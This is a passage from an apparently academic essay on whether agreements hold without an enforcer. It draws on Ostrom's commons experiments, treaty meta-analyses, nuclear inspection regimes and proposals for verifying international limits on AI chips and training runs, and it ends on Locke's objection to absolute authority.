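People who share a fishery or an irrigation canal face Hobbes's problem on a small scale. Each gains by taking more than a fair share, but all lose if everyone does. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying whether such people can restrain themselves without a government forcing them to. Laboratory experiments on this question can separate the effect of making an agreement from the effect of punishing those who break it, which is rarely possible when studying historical treaties.

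### Agreements and fines in the laboratory

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) took the title of *Covenants with and without a Sword* from Hobbes and tested his claim that agreements don't hold without an enforcer. In their experiments, groups of eight people had 25 tokens each to invest in every round. A token invested privately always returned 5 points. Tokens invested in a shared resource returned more at first, but each additional token lowered the return on all the others, as each extra boat does in a crowded fishery. A group's investment of *X* tokens in the shared resource returned 23*X* − *X*²/4 points in total.

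By putting *X* tokens into the shared resource, the group earned 18*X* − *X*²/4 points more than it would have by investing them privately. This surplus peaked at 324 points when the group put in 36 tokens. But anyone who added another token bore only part of the loss it caused. Eight players who each looked after their own earnings would put in 64 tokens in total, cutting the surplus to 128 points, about 40 per cent of the maximum.

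Some groups could talk, but their agreements were not binding. In other groups, members could not talk but could pay a fee to fine one another. In the remaining groups, members could both talk and impose fines.

| What the group could do | Share of the best possible yield | Share left after the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
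| Fine, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with fines that the experimenters introduced | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once, with fines that the group voted to adopt | 93% | 90% |

A single discussion more than doubled the yield, so agreements without an enforcer did affect behavior, at least at these stakes. But the agreements were fragile, and about a quarter of later decisions broke them. Fines alone left people worse off than no fines. Groups took somewhat less from the resource, but they lost more by fining each other than they gained, and some people fined others out of revenge.

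Groups that voted for fines broke their agreements in about 4 per cent of decisions, so they rarely had to pay for punishment. Groups that voted against fines broke their agreements ten times as often and got 56 per cent of the best yield. The comparison is imperfect because people who were ready to cooperate may also have been more willing to vote for fines, and only a handful of groups held the vote.

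In a later experiment, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, fines increased neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not people could also talk. Talking did help, and people who could talk did not need fines. In both studies, fines alone were not enough, but the results differ on whether fines add anything to an agreement. Ostrom and other researchers also tried a more lifelike game, in which people moved around a screen to harvest tokens. According to *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), talking again did more good than punishment.

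Many other experiments have found that fines do increase cooperation. Most used a simpler game in which each contribution adds the same amount to the common good. The group then does best if everyone gives everything, and anyone can see who has given less. In Ostrom's game, the group does best when its eight members invest a total of 36 tokens. That is 4.5 each, but they can invest only whole tokens. If they cannot talk, they cannot tell whether someone who invests six is cheating.

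Even in the simpler game, fines seem to work better when the people fined know why. *Punish and Voice* describes an experiment in which groups of four played thirty rounds and could punish one another only in the middle ten. Average earnings fell from 23.75 to 21.43 when members could only punish, but rose from 24.94 to 28.03 when they could also send a message about how people ought to behave.

The follow-up, *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, let people retaliate against whoever had punished them, as states usually can. Earnings then fell from 25.07 to 22.64 with punishment alone. When a message accompanied the punishment, earnings barely changed, from 26.69 to 26.55, so the message seems to have prevented a loss but not produced a gain.

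These results favour Hadfield and Weingast's view that punishment needs a shared definition of wrongdoing. *The Hard Problem of Cooperation* likewise distinguishes the power to punish from an institution, which also needs shared rules for using that power. But people in these experiments reached their agreements by talking and could drop them at will, so the results support informal norms at least as much as binding rules.

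### Peers and central punishers

People may also accept punishment voluntarily once they see that it works. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), 84 students chose in each of thirty rounds between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and one whose members could not. Only about a third chose the group with punishment at first. By the end, almost everyone had joined it and was contributing nearly everything, while contributions in the other group had collapsed.

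The students could see how well people in each group were doing, so the experiment slightly resembles the league that Kant hoped would grow by example. However, once contributions had collapsed outside the group with punishment, no student could gain by staying out of it, whereas a state that expects to win an arms race may gain by staying out of a treaty.

Gürerk and colleagues let group members punish one another. In *Centralized Sanctioning and Legitimate Authority Promote Cooperation in Humans*, Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) instead gave that power to a single monitor. Their subjects were 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 groups. The farmers elected some monitors, and the researchers chose others at random. Farmers contributed more under an elected monitor, even before the monitor had punished anyone.

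Elected and randomly chosen monitors had the same powers, so the difference probably came from how they were selected. This supports Wendt's emphasis on legitimacy and suggests that a world authority created by conquest would need more force to get the same obedience than one its members had chosen. But the farmers' monitor had no army and could not take anyone's land.

*Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) describes Wai Fung Lam's study of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal. Systems that farmers governed themselves were in better condition, supplied more water and produced better harvests than those a government agency ran, even though many of the government's systems had more modern engineering. Lam's analysis accounted for each system's size, terrain and number of farmers. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Ostrom's award, insiders are generally better than outsiders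 at monitoring and enforcing rules.

The Nepalese farmers appointed monitors to catch people who broke their rules, and they punished offenders. Their success is evidence that local enforcement works better than distant enforcement, but it does not show that rules work without enforcement.

### From students and farmers to states

In all of the laboratory experiments, the experimenters acted as something close to a sovereign. They counted the tokens accurately, collected every fine and paid everyone at the end, and no player could attack another. The farmers also lived under a national government. States lack the help that Ostrom noted a larger authority can give a local group: accurate information, a place to settle disputes and backing for the group's own punishments.

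Ostrom also listed conditions that make people more likely to govern a resource themselves: they depend on it for much of their living, care about the future, can easily get reliable information about its condition, and trust one another to keep promises. Rival states lack that trust, and they often lack the information too because they keep their weapons secret. The farmers' success therefore does not show that rules would create trust between governments that start without it.

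The stakes in these games were also much lower. A student who trusted the wrong people lost a little money and received 25 new tokens in the next round. No player grew steadily stronger than the rest, so the games leave out the shifts in power that Fearon and Powell thought so dangerous. In a group of eight, seven people can punish a cheat, but some of the most important arms treaties have had only two members.

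States can also eliminate one another, which raises the discount factor of 0.5 that cooperation required in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that cheating destroys the rival with probability *e*, and that the cheat then earns 3 in every later round, as much as if cooperation had continued. The discount factor has to be at least:

1/(2 − *e*)

If *e* is one half, the threshold rises to two thirds. If cheating is certain to destroy the rival, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

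States also make decisions as groups, and groups seem worse at cooperating than individuals. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut et al., 2003) combined 130 comparisons from laboratory studies and found that groups competed with each other considerably more than individuals did. Experiments on individuals may therefore make cooperation between governments look easier than it is.

### The record of treaties

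Treaties involve the kinds of states and stakes in question, but researchers cannot assign them to countries at random. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties statistically. They could combine the results of 82 studies, yielding 199 estimates across 53 treaties.

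Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no measurable benefit, although some may have had too few good studies to detect one. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to do better, perhaps because a large group weakens a text until everyone can accept it.

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman examined whether the design of a treaty made a difference outside trade and finance. Enforcement provisions, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. They concluded that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

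This apparently strong support for Hobbes rests on very few treaties. Yun's *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* reported how many of them had enforcement provisions.

| Subject of the treaties | Number studied | Number with enforcement provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security | 28 | 0 |

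The finding about enforcement outside trade and finance therefore depends on two environmental treaties. None of the security treaties had enforcement provisions, so the study cannot show whether such provisions would help. It also counted only formal provisions, and Koremenos argued that states may expect punishment even when a treaty does not mention it.

Abram and Antonia Chayes, lawyers quoted in *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006), thought that trying to include penalties in treaties was "largely a waste of time". They believed that governments usually break treaties because the terms are unclear or because they lack the means to comply, and that they need help more than punishment. Hoffman's results count against this view, but two treaties are too few to settle the matter.

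Research on economic sanctions, the nearest thing to peer punishment among states, does not settle whether agreements hold without an outside enforcer either. *A meta-analysis of determinants of success and failure of economic sanctions* combined 37 studies published between 1985 and 2018. Their findings differed mainly because of the data and statistical controls used, the quality of the publication and the characteristics of the researchers.

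The process of agreeing to a treaty may matter more than its legal force. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman explained that studies of ratification found much smaller effects than studies of signing, and that studies of a treaty's entry into force found none. He took this as a sign that treaties work by changing what governments consider normal. But governments may also sign a treaty when they have already decided to change their policy, in which case the treaty causes little of the change.

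### Why joining a treaty proves so little

States usually choose which treaties to join, so members may differ from outsiders before a treaty has any effect. For example, if 20 out of 100 states want nuclear weapons, a treaty banning them might attract 5 of those 20 and 75 of the other 80. About 6 per cent of members (5 out of 80) would then want the weapons, compared with 75 per cent of outsiders (15 out of 20), even if the treaty changed nobody's behaviour. Anyone who only compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the treaty had a large effect.

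Real states do sort themselves this way. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied the 109 states that could join regional treaties banning nuclear weapons. States were less likely to ratify if they were involved in military conflicts or had resources useful for a nuclear programme, either of which could give them a reason to keep open the option of building nuclear weapons.

Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. Hoffman and his team found that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier suggested that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences if they break them. If conditions in those countries would have deteriorated anyway, it is wrong to attribute the decline to the treaty.

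Even if states join only the treaties they already mean to keep, those treaties may restrain them later. In 2005 the political scientist Jana von Stein argued that the governments that promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain payments abroad were mostly those already inclined to comply. A reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), disputed her statistics and pointed out that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. A government may join sincerely and be tempted to cheat years later, when conditions or leaders have changed.

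### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty matters more to this debate than any trade agreement, because a state that complies gives up a weapon that might ensure its survival. Members without nuclear weapons agree to forgo them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear facilities, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has succeeded in producing nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

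Statistical studies are less unanimous. Of the 13 covered in a companion article, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Few countries have built nuclear weapons, and governments hide their programmes, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change the result.

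Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to account for the possibility that countries with less interest in nuclear weapons were more likely to join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that were similarly likely to ratify and resembled them in other ways. They estimated that members were about one-sixth as likely as non-members to pursue nuclear weapons in a given year (1.14 per cent compared with 6.65 per cent).

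This method can only remove differences that researchers can measure. The most important difference is how much a government wants the bomb, and a government that wants it has good reason to hide it. CSIS described several kinds of member. Some governments never wanted nuclear weapons and joined gladly. Others wanted them but joined under pressure from allies, and then inspections and the threat of sanctions stood in their way. A new leader might also inherit membership and regret it, but fear that expelling the inspectors would reveal the intention to build a bomb. The treaty restrains only governments that want the bomb, and membership records do not show which ones do.

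Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. Kaplow later examined statistical evidence and government deliberations in several cases in *Signing Away the Bomb*, and also concluded that the treaty had slowed proliferation. It probably has, though by less than the sixfold difference suggests, because governments that secretly want the bomb are more likely to stay out of it.

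CSIS attributed part of the treaty's effect to countries willing to enforce it with sanctions or military force. As in Hadfield and Weingast's model, the members punish violations themselves. Punishment is easiest against much weaker countries, so the treaty's success is a poor guide to whether the largest nuclear powers would keep to limits they agreed with each other.

### Keeping an agreement and being trusted

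Nearly all of this research measures what people or governments did, and few studies measure suspicion. A state can keep an agreement for years and still frighten its rivals, especially if they think only the threat of punishment restrains it. The European Leadership Network (2026) reported that wars and great-power rivalry were increasing mistrust within the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many NATO members thought it logical to discuss a European nuclear deterrent because they feared Russia's long-term intentions and worried that American support was declining.

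A treaty can also reduce suspicion without changing anyone's behaviour. In the imaginary example, a state picked at random has a 20 per cent chance of wanting nuclear weapons. Once it joins the treaty, its rivals can lower their estimate to about 6 per cent. Kaplow (2015) similarly argued that real institutions can provide useful information about states' intentions even if they only screen their members. If so, critics cannot conclude that treaties do nothing to reduce fear just because states join only those they would have kept anyway.

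This reassurance has limits. If all 20 states that wanted the bomb had joined to look innocent, membership would be no evidence of innocence. Screening also increases suspicion of states that stay out, from 20 to 75 per cent in the example.

Talking may reduce suspicion in the laboratory too. Janssen, Lee and Tyson listed several reasons why it improves results, including that people get better at judging who is cooperative. But talking also helps people understand the game, make promises, form norms and feel part of a group, so better results after a discussion don't prove that people have become less suspicious.

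The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi (1986), in *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good*, measured people's trust directly and put them in groups of four, where they could pay into a fund that punished the least cooperative member. Distrustful people cooperated less than others without a fund but paid more into it when there was one, and their cooperation rose sharply when the punishment was severe. This suggests that the most suspicious states might be the most willing to pay for a common power, although the people in the experiment had no reason to fear the fund itself.

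Enforcement may also prevent people from learning to trust each other. In *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust*, Malhotra and Murnighan (2002) let some people cooperate under binding contracts and others under non-binding ones, then removed the contracts. Trust fell further among those whose contracts had been binding, apparently because they had attributed their partner's good behaviour to the contract rather than to the partner. If governments reason the same way, a long record of compliance with a strictly enforced treaty may do little to reassure them once the treaty expires.

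## Whether rivals can check each other without exposing their secrets

Neither a government nor a world authority could punish a breach it never discovered. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a discount factor of only 0.5 was enough to sustain cooperation, assuming that the victim noticed cheating at once and retaliated in the next round. But a secret weapons programme can run for years before anyone outside learns of it.

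### The cost of finding out late

Suppose that state A can cheat for *k* rounds before B finds out, after which both defect for good. In each of those rounds A earns 5 instead of 3, and in every later round it earns 1 instead of 3. Valued today, A's gain and loss are:

- 2(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) gained before B finds out
- 2δᵏ/(1 − δ) lost afterwards

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when δᵏ is 0.5 or more. If B finds out after one round, the condition is the same as before. A delay of three rounds raises the required discount factor to about 0.79, and a delay of ten raises it to about 0.93. An authority that fines cheats faces a similar problem. A fine of 2 cancels the gain from one round of cheating, but a state that goes undetected for three rounds has gained up to 6.

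Inspection doesn't have to be perfect, though. Suppose B has the same chance, *q*, of catching A in every round that A cheats. A then does best to comply if the discount factor, δ, is at least 1/(1 + *q*). If δ is 0.9, a one-in-nine chance is enough, because A would have to escape detection round after round. This works only if cheating pays off gradually, since later inspections come too late if a single undetected round gives A a decisive weapon.

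### Why inspection can be dangerous

Even mediocre inspection helps a lot, yet rivals rarely agree to it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this is because inspectors can learn about more than the weapons they come to check. In the paper's model, one state might arm while its rival watches. The first state can admit inspectors, or it can stay closed and leave the rival to rely on spies and satellites. Admitting inspectors makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also show an attacker where to strike. A deal therefore needs enough openness to reassure the rival, but not so much that the rival would rather exploit what it has learned.

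Coe and Vaynman found that if inspectors learned only whether a state was cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the rival would learn of a breach as soon as it began and could respond at least as well as if there had never been a deal.

A deal can become impossible if inspections reveal too much, as an example with invented numbers shows. With a discount factor of 0.9, a peace worth 3 a round is worth 30 in total, and *q*, the chance that inspectors catch a cheat each round, must be at least one in nine. Suppose that a surprise attack on the inspected state is worth 20 to its rival without inspections and 20 + 30*q* with them, because better inspectors also see more targets. The rival prefers peace as long as *q* is no more than one third, so any *q* between one ninth and one third suits both sides. Now suppose the inspectors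 learn much more about the state's defences, and the attack is worth 20 + 100*q*. The upper limit falls to one in ten, which is below the required one in nine, so any inspection good enough to reassure the rival would also tempt it to attack.

How much inspections expose depends largely on what else is near the weapons. Inspectors can check a ban on producing plutonium or enriched uranium by visiting a few large plants. To check that nobody is turning the material into bombs, they might have to visit many military bases, where bomb-making can pass for ordinary explosives testing.

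Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in shipyards where spies could watch. They did not agree to limit armies or aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and only inspectors could have checked compliance. The British government feared that inspectors would discover how little its forces had in stock.

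Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

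Governments can also use secrecy as an excuse to refuse inspection. When Soviet leaders looked into their military's objections in the 1980s, they concluded that the generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. The trade-off between inspection and secrecy is real, but a state's own account of its severity deserves some doubt.

### Four arms control regimes

Four agreements on nuclear and biological weapons took very different approaches to inspection.

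| Agreement | Who inspected | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Nobody | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Americans and Soviets, in each other's countries | Both sides destroyed a whole class of missiles |
| Safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Staff of an international agency | Diverting material from declared plants became risky, but hidden plants remained a problem |
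| Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), 1991 | Argentines in Brazil and Brazilians in Argentina | Two secretive nuclear programmes opened up to each other |

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At about the time it joined the convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people on germ weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, 14 years after the convention came into force. With yearly rounds,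 sustaining cooperation despite a delay that long requires a discount factor of about 0.95.

Suspicion was mutual, even though the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969. Ken Alibek, deputy head of the Soviet agency Biopreparat, believed that the United States was still secretly making them until he toured American sites in 1991. Later attempts to add inspections ran into the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets. Russia, Britain and the United States began visiting one another's sites in the 1990s but fell out over access to military ones. In 2001 Washington rejected a draft inspection protocol, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

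In the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. Coe and Vaynman describe how a narrower design saved the treaty. Inspectors would get close access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. Both governments knew that this would miss some violations but judged it good enough. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

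Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power probably mattered as much as the sensor. Vaynman argues in a later book that a new leader can make arms control possible, because a state that expected deception may now take a calculated risk, protected by intensive verification. The INF inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

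The IAEA's inspectors count nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras. The agency bases its deadlines for detecting missing material on how long a cheat would need to make a weapon from it. It aims to notice within a month if enough separated plutonium for a bomb, about 8 kilograms, has gone missing. The deadline is three months for plutonium still in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

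International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors are good at monitoring what states declare, but they can miss what states hide. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited. The agency has since gained wider access in countries that accept an additional protocol, but military sites remain sensitive. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They defend this omission because opening the bases might have made the deal too dangerous for Iran to sign.

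Argentina and Brazil had both built enrichment plants in secret and refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered discriminatory. In the late 1980s their presidents visited each other's plants. In 1991 the two countries set up ABACC, a joint agency whose inspectors work only in the other country. The IAEA inspects alongside them and draws its own conclusions. Brazil still kept some secrets under this arrangement. It later put panels around its centrifuges and let IAEA inspectors check the surrounding equipment instead.

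Brazil and Argentina had not fought each other since the nineteenth century, and both had replaced military governments with elected ones before they set up ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency. So the agency did not create the trust between them. It may have usefully protected that trust from later governments, but their case is weak evidence of what mutual inspection would do for two states that expect war.

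### Finding the chips

In artificial intelligence, as in biology, the same equipment does both harmless and dangerous work. But AI also resembles the nuclear case, because building the most advanced models takes large numbers of specialised chips that few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print them, and three companies make the memory they need. Inspectors at those few factories could track new chips from the start.

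Chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

Koopmanschap and Barten measure hidden sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually recognise. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of coolers as other buildings, and 100 fit in a shipping container. These detection limits apply when nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state were trying, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to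 conceal.

Whether that matters depends on the rule. Four of the proposals they compare would cap training runs (the long computations that produce models) at somewhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. A hidden site with 10,000 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would pass 10²⁴ in three days and 10²⁵ in a month, but would need eight years to reach 10²⁷. Loose limits are therefore much easier to police than tight ones. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that limiting warheads to a hundred needs less monitoring than banning them, because a few hidden weapons change less when a hundred are allowed.

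Better algorithms will change these numbers by letting developers achieve the same result with less computing. If efficiency tripled every year, a task that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. A verification system that works when states sign the treaty could be out of date before they renew it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that research on new algorithms could take place in small secret data centres. Monitoring would still stop developers from using the results on the largest clusters, which inspectors would probably know about.

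### Checking a computation without reading it

Inspectors who could read everything on a rival's chips could also copy its best AI model, since a model is a very large file, whereas looking at a missile isn't enough to copy it. The transparency problem is therefore potentially worse for AI than for earlier weapons, but computation also offers ways around it that missiles do not.

One method, which several of the technical surveys discuss, is to run part of the work again:

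1. As its chips work, the developer records digital fingerprints of the code, data and results. These commit it to one version of events without revealing the contents.
2. The inspectors choose some stretches of the work at random.
3. A sealed cluster of computers, which both sides have examined, repeats those stretches.
4. Only the verdict, match or mismatch, leaves the cluster.

If 1 per cent of the recorded stretches are false, a random test of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the false ones. Inspectors would also need to know that the records are complete. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre shows that its declared work leaves its chips too little time for a forbidden training run. Inspectors could check the chips' total use with power meters and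 taps on the network cables.

Random checks are much less likely to catch small violations than large ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a secure processor to every AI chip to report on it or restrict it. If inspectors examined one finished device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices. But a single sabotaged device may be enough to smuggle out a model, and inspectors would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of catching it.

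| Proposed check | What it would reveal | How ready it is | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Where the large sites are | In use | Small or disguised sites |
| Inspectors who count chips | Layout and equipment | Usable now, given access | Undeclared chips, and what the declared ones compute |
| Timing a chip's replies to trusted servers | The chip's rough location | New | Chips whose secret key a state has extracted |
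| Network taps and power meters | Traces of all the work, which could leak | Needs research and testing | Undeclared chips |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Little, if the sealed cluster is secure | Needs a cluster that both sides trust | Undeclared chips, and data built to fool the test |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever staff know, including unrelated secrets | Usable now | Small, loyal teams |

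The timing check relies on the speed of light, because a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds cannot have come from more than 750 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates it as not invasive, whereas on-site inspection is both the most established method and the most invasive. More established methods are generally more invasive, and engineers have yet to build most of the methods that would protect secrets best.

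*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining verification methods to compensate for the weaknesses of each. It describes six largely independent layers: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If three independent layers each had only a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, at least one would expose it about two times in three. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to circumvent the hardware layers until the technology improves substantially.

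*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the problem of who builds the monitoring device. It proposes recording traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world, without a processor that both sides have to trust. The recordings would be raw evidence of what the cluster did, and someone would still have to work out whether it complied.

Military computing is the hardest case, because even its location is a secret. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests sealing chips in standard shipping containers after a joint inspection. The owner could then move the containers anywhere, and they would keep sending proof that nobody had tampered with them. But a rival might set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and locate each container from the time its sensors reacted. The paper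 proposes shielding and less precise sensors, and it calls the whole idea speculative.

### "We can't verify"

In September 2026, David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, contrasted China with the Soviet Union during the Cold War and said of AI commitments that "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). He concluded that the United States should not give China the advantage by holding back.

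He has a fair point about the present. In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, though they probably could after five years of serious effort. They rated states' ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited and expected it to still be limited after those five years. When Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should take part in military decisions, neither government explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

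But Sacks's comparison with the Cold War undercuts his argument, because Washington could not verify limits on Soviet missiles at first either. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman think similar talks succeeded a few years later because satellites had made it possible to count the silos. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators solved. It also suggests building an incomplete system early, so that states could close the gaps quickly once they wanted to.

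In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) accepts that perfect verification is impossible but considers it unnecessary, because an agreement only has to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences bad enough, that complying is the better choice. The mathematics of repeated games implies the same. The Korea Times opinion article *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) sets a lower aim, which is for each side to see enough of what the other fears and how it is responding that suspicion stops being an excuse for recklessness. That would help with an assurance problem but would do little against a government determined to cheat.

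Even people who want to keep ahead of China have a reason to develop verification tools. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the American government both to extend its lead and to speed up verification technology for parties that distrust each other. The most recent study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), was written by Chinese and Western researchers for the Safe AI Forum and discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. For example, inspectors could test a claim that a certain cluster trained no model above a certain size, but not a promise to develop AI responsibly. Shih and colleagues group the methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity and call for more research and testing with governments and industry.

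Detection also gives a rival little reason to comply if it expects no response to a violation. The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The dispute over Russia's cruise missile fits this complaint, since the United States stayed in the treaty for five years after making its accusation. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, like many technical proposals, does not cover the response to a violation.

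### Whose inspectors

A neutral inspectorate might avoid the trade-off by going everywhere and telling the other side only whether the inspected state was complying. Coe and Vaynman agree that this would work in principle, but they warn that the inspectorate might hide evidence of cheating, or that a rival's spies might infiltrate it, as American intelligence reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq.

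In the earlier case where mutual inspection was impossible, the rival's attack was worth 20 + 100*q*. Suppose that a neutral inspectorate leaks only a quarter of what it learns, which lowers the attack's value to 20 + 25*q*, and reports 60 per cent of the cheating it discovers. A deal is now possible if the inspectors have between a 19 and a 40 per cent chance of discovering a breach each round. If they reported only a quarter of the cheating they discovered, no level of inspection would satisfy both sides. A neutral body can therefore do better than the rivals' own inspectors even if it leaks some secrets and fails to report some cheating, but it cannot do much of either.

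A different advantage of mutual inspection is that each government trusts its own inspectors. Argentina did not have to wonder whether an IAEA official was softening findings about Brazil. For states with dangerous secrets, combining mutual and outside inspection seems more promising than using either alone, and ABACC and the IAEA already work this way. China also has experience with outside inspectors, since the IAEA works with Chinese regulators at civil nuclear sites. *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests this as a precedent for AI.

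Aarne and Petrie describe a chip with two security processors, one from each bloc, that locks if their outputs disagree. Each bloc would need to trust only its own processor and the enclosure protecting both, which the blocs could build in nested layers. They also suggest that an international body could oversee the factories, with staff from each bloc present at all times.

A processor that can certify what a chip is doing may also be able to shut the chip down. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. A state willing to let an inspectorate count its chips might still fear one that could switch them off.

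## Whether a central authority removes fear or becomes its object

A central authority strong enough to protect states from each other could also threaten them. If it can switch off an aggressor's chips, for example, it can switch off any other member's. Its advocates therefore have to explain why members should fear it less than they fear their neighbours.

### Polecats and lions

The best-known version of this objection is about kings. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), Locke mocked the idea that people could escape the dangers of life without government by submitting to an absolute monarch. He wrote that they would be avoiding polecats and foxes while thinking it safe to be devoured by lions.

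Locke argued that people leave the state of nature when they can take their quarrels to a common judge. Nobody can judge between an absolute monarch and a subject, so those two remain in a state of nature, and only the monarch has an army. He thought it much worse to be at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others than at the mercy of 100,000 separate men.

Hobbes had already replied that the worst a government does is slight compared with the miseries of civil war. The two philosophers disagree partly about odds. In the earlier example, an arms race was worth 1 to each state and a working authority was worth 3. If an authority that turned against a state would be worth −*D* to it, the state should join only if it thinks the chance of this is at most 2/(3 + *D*).

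| Value of living under an abusive authority | Highest chance of abuse at which joining makes sense |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 |
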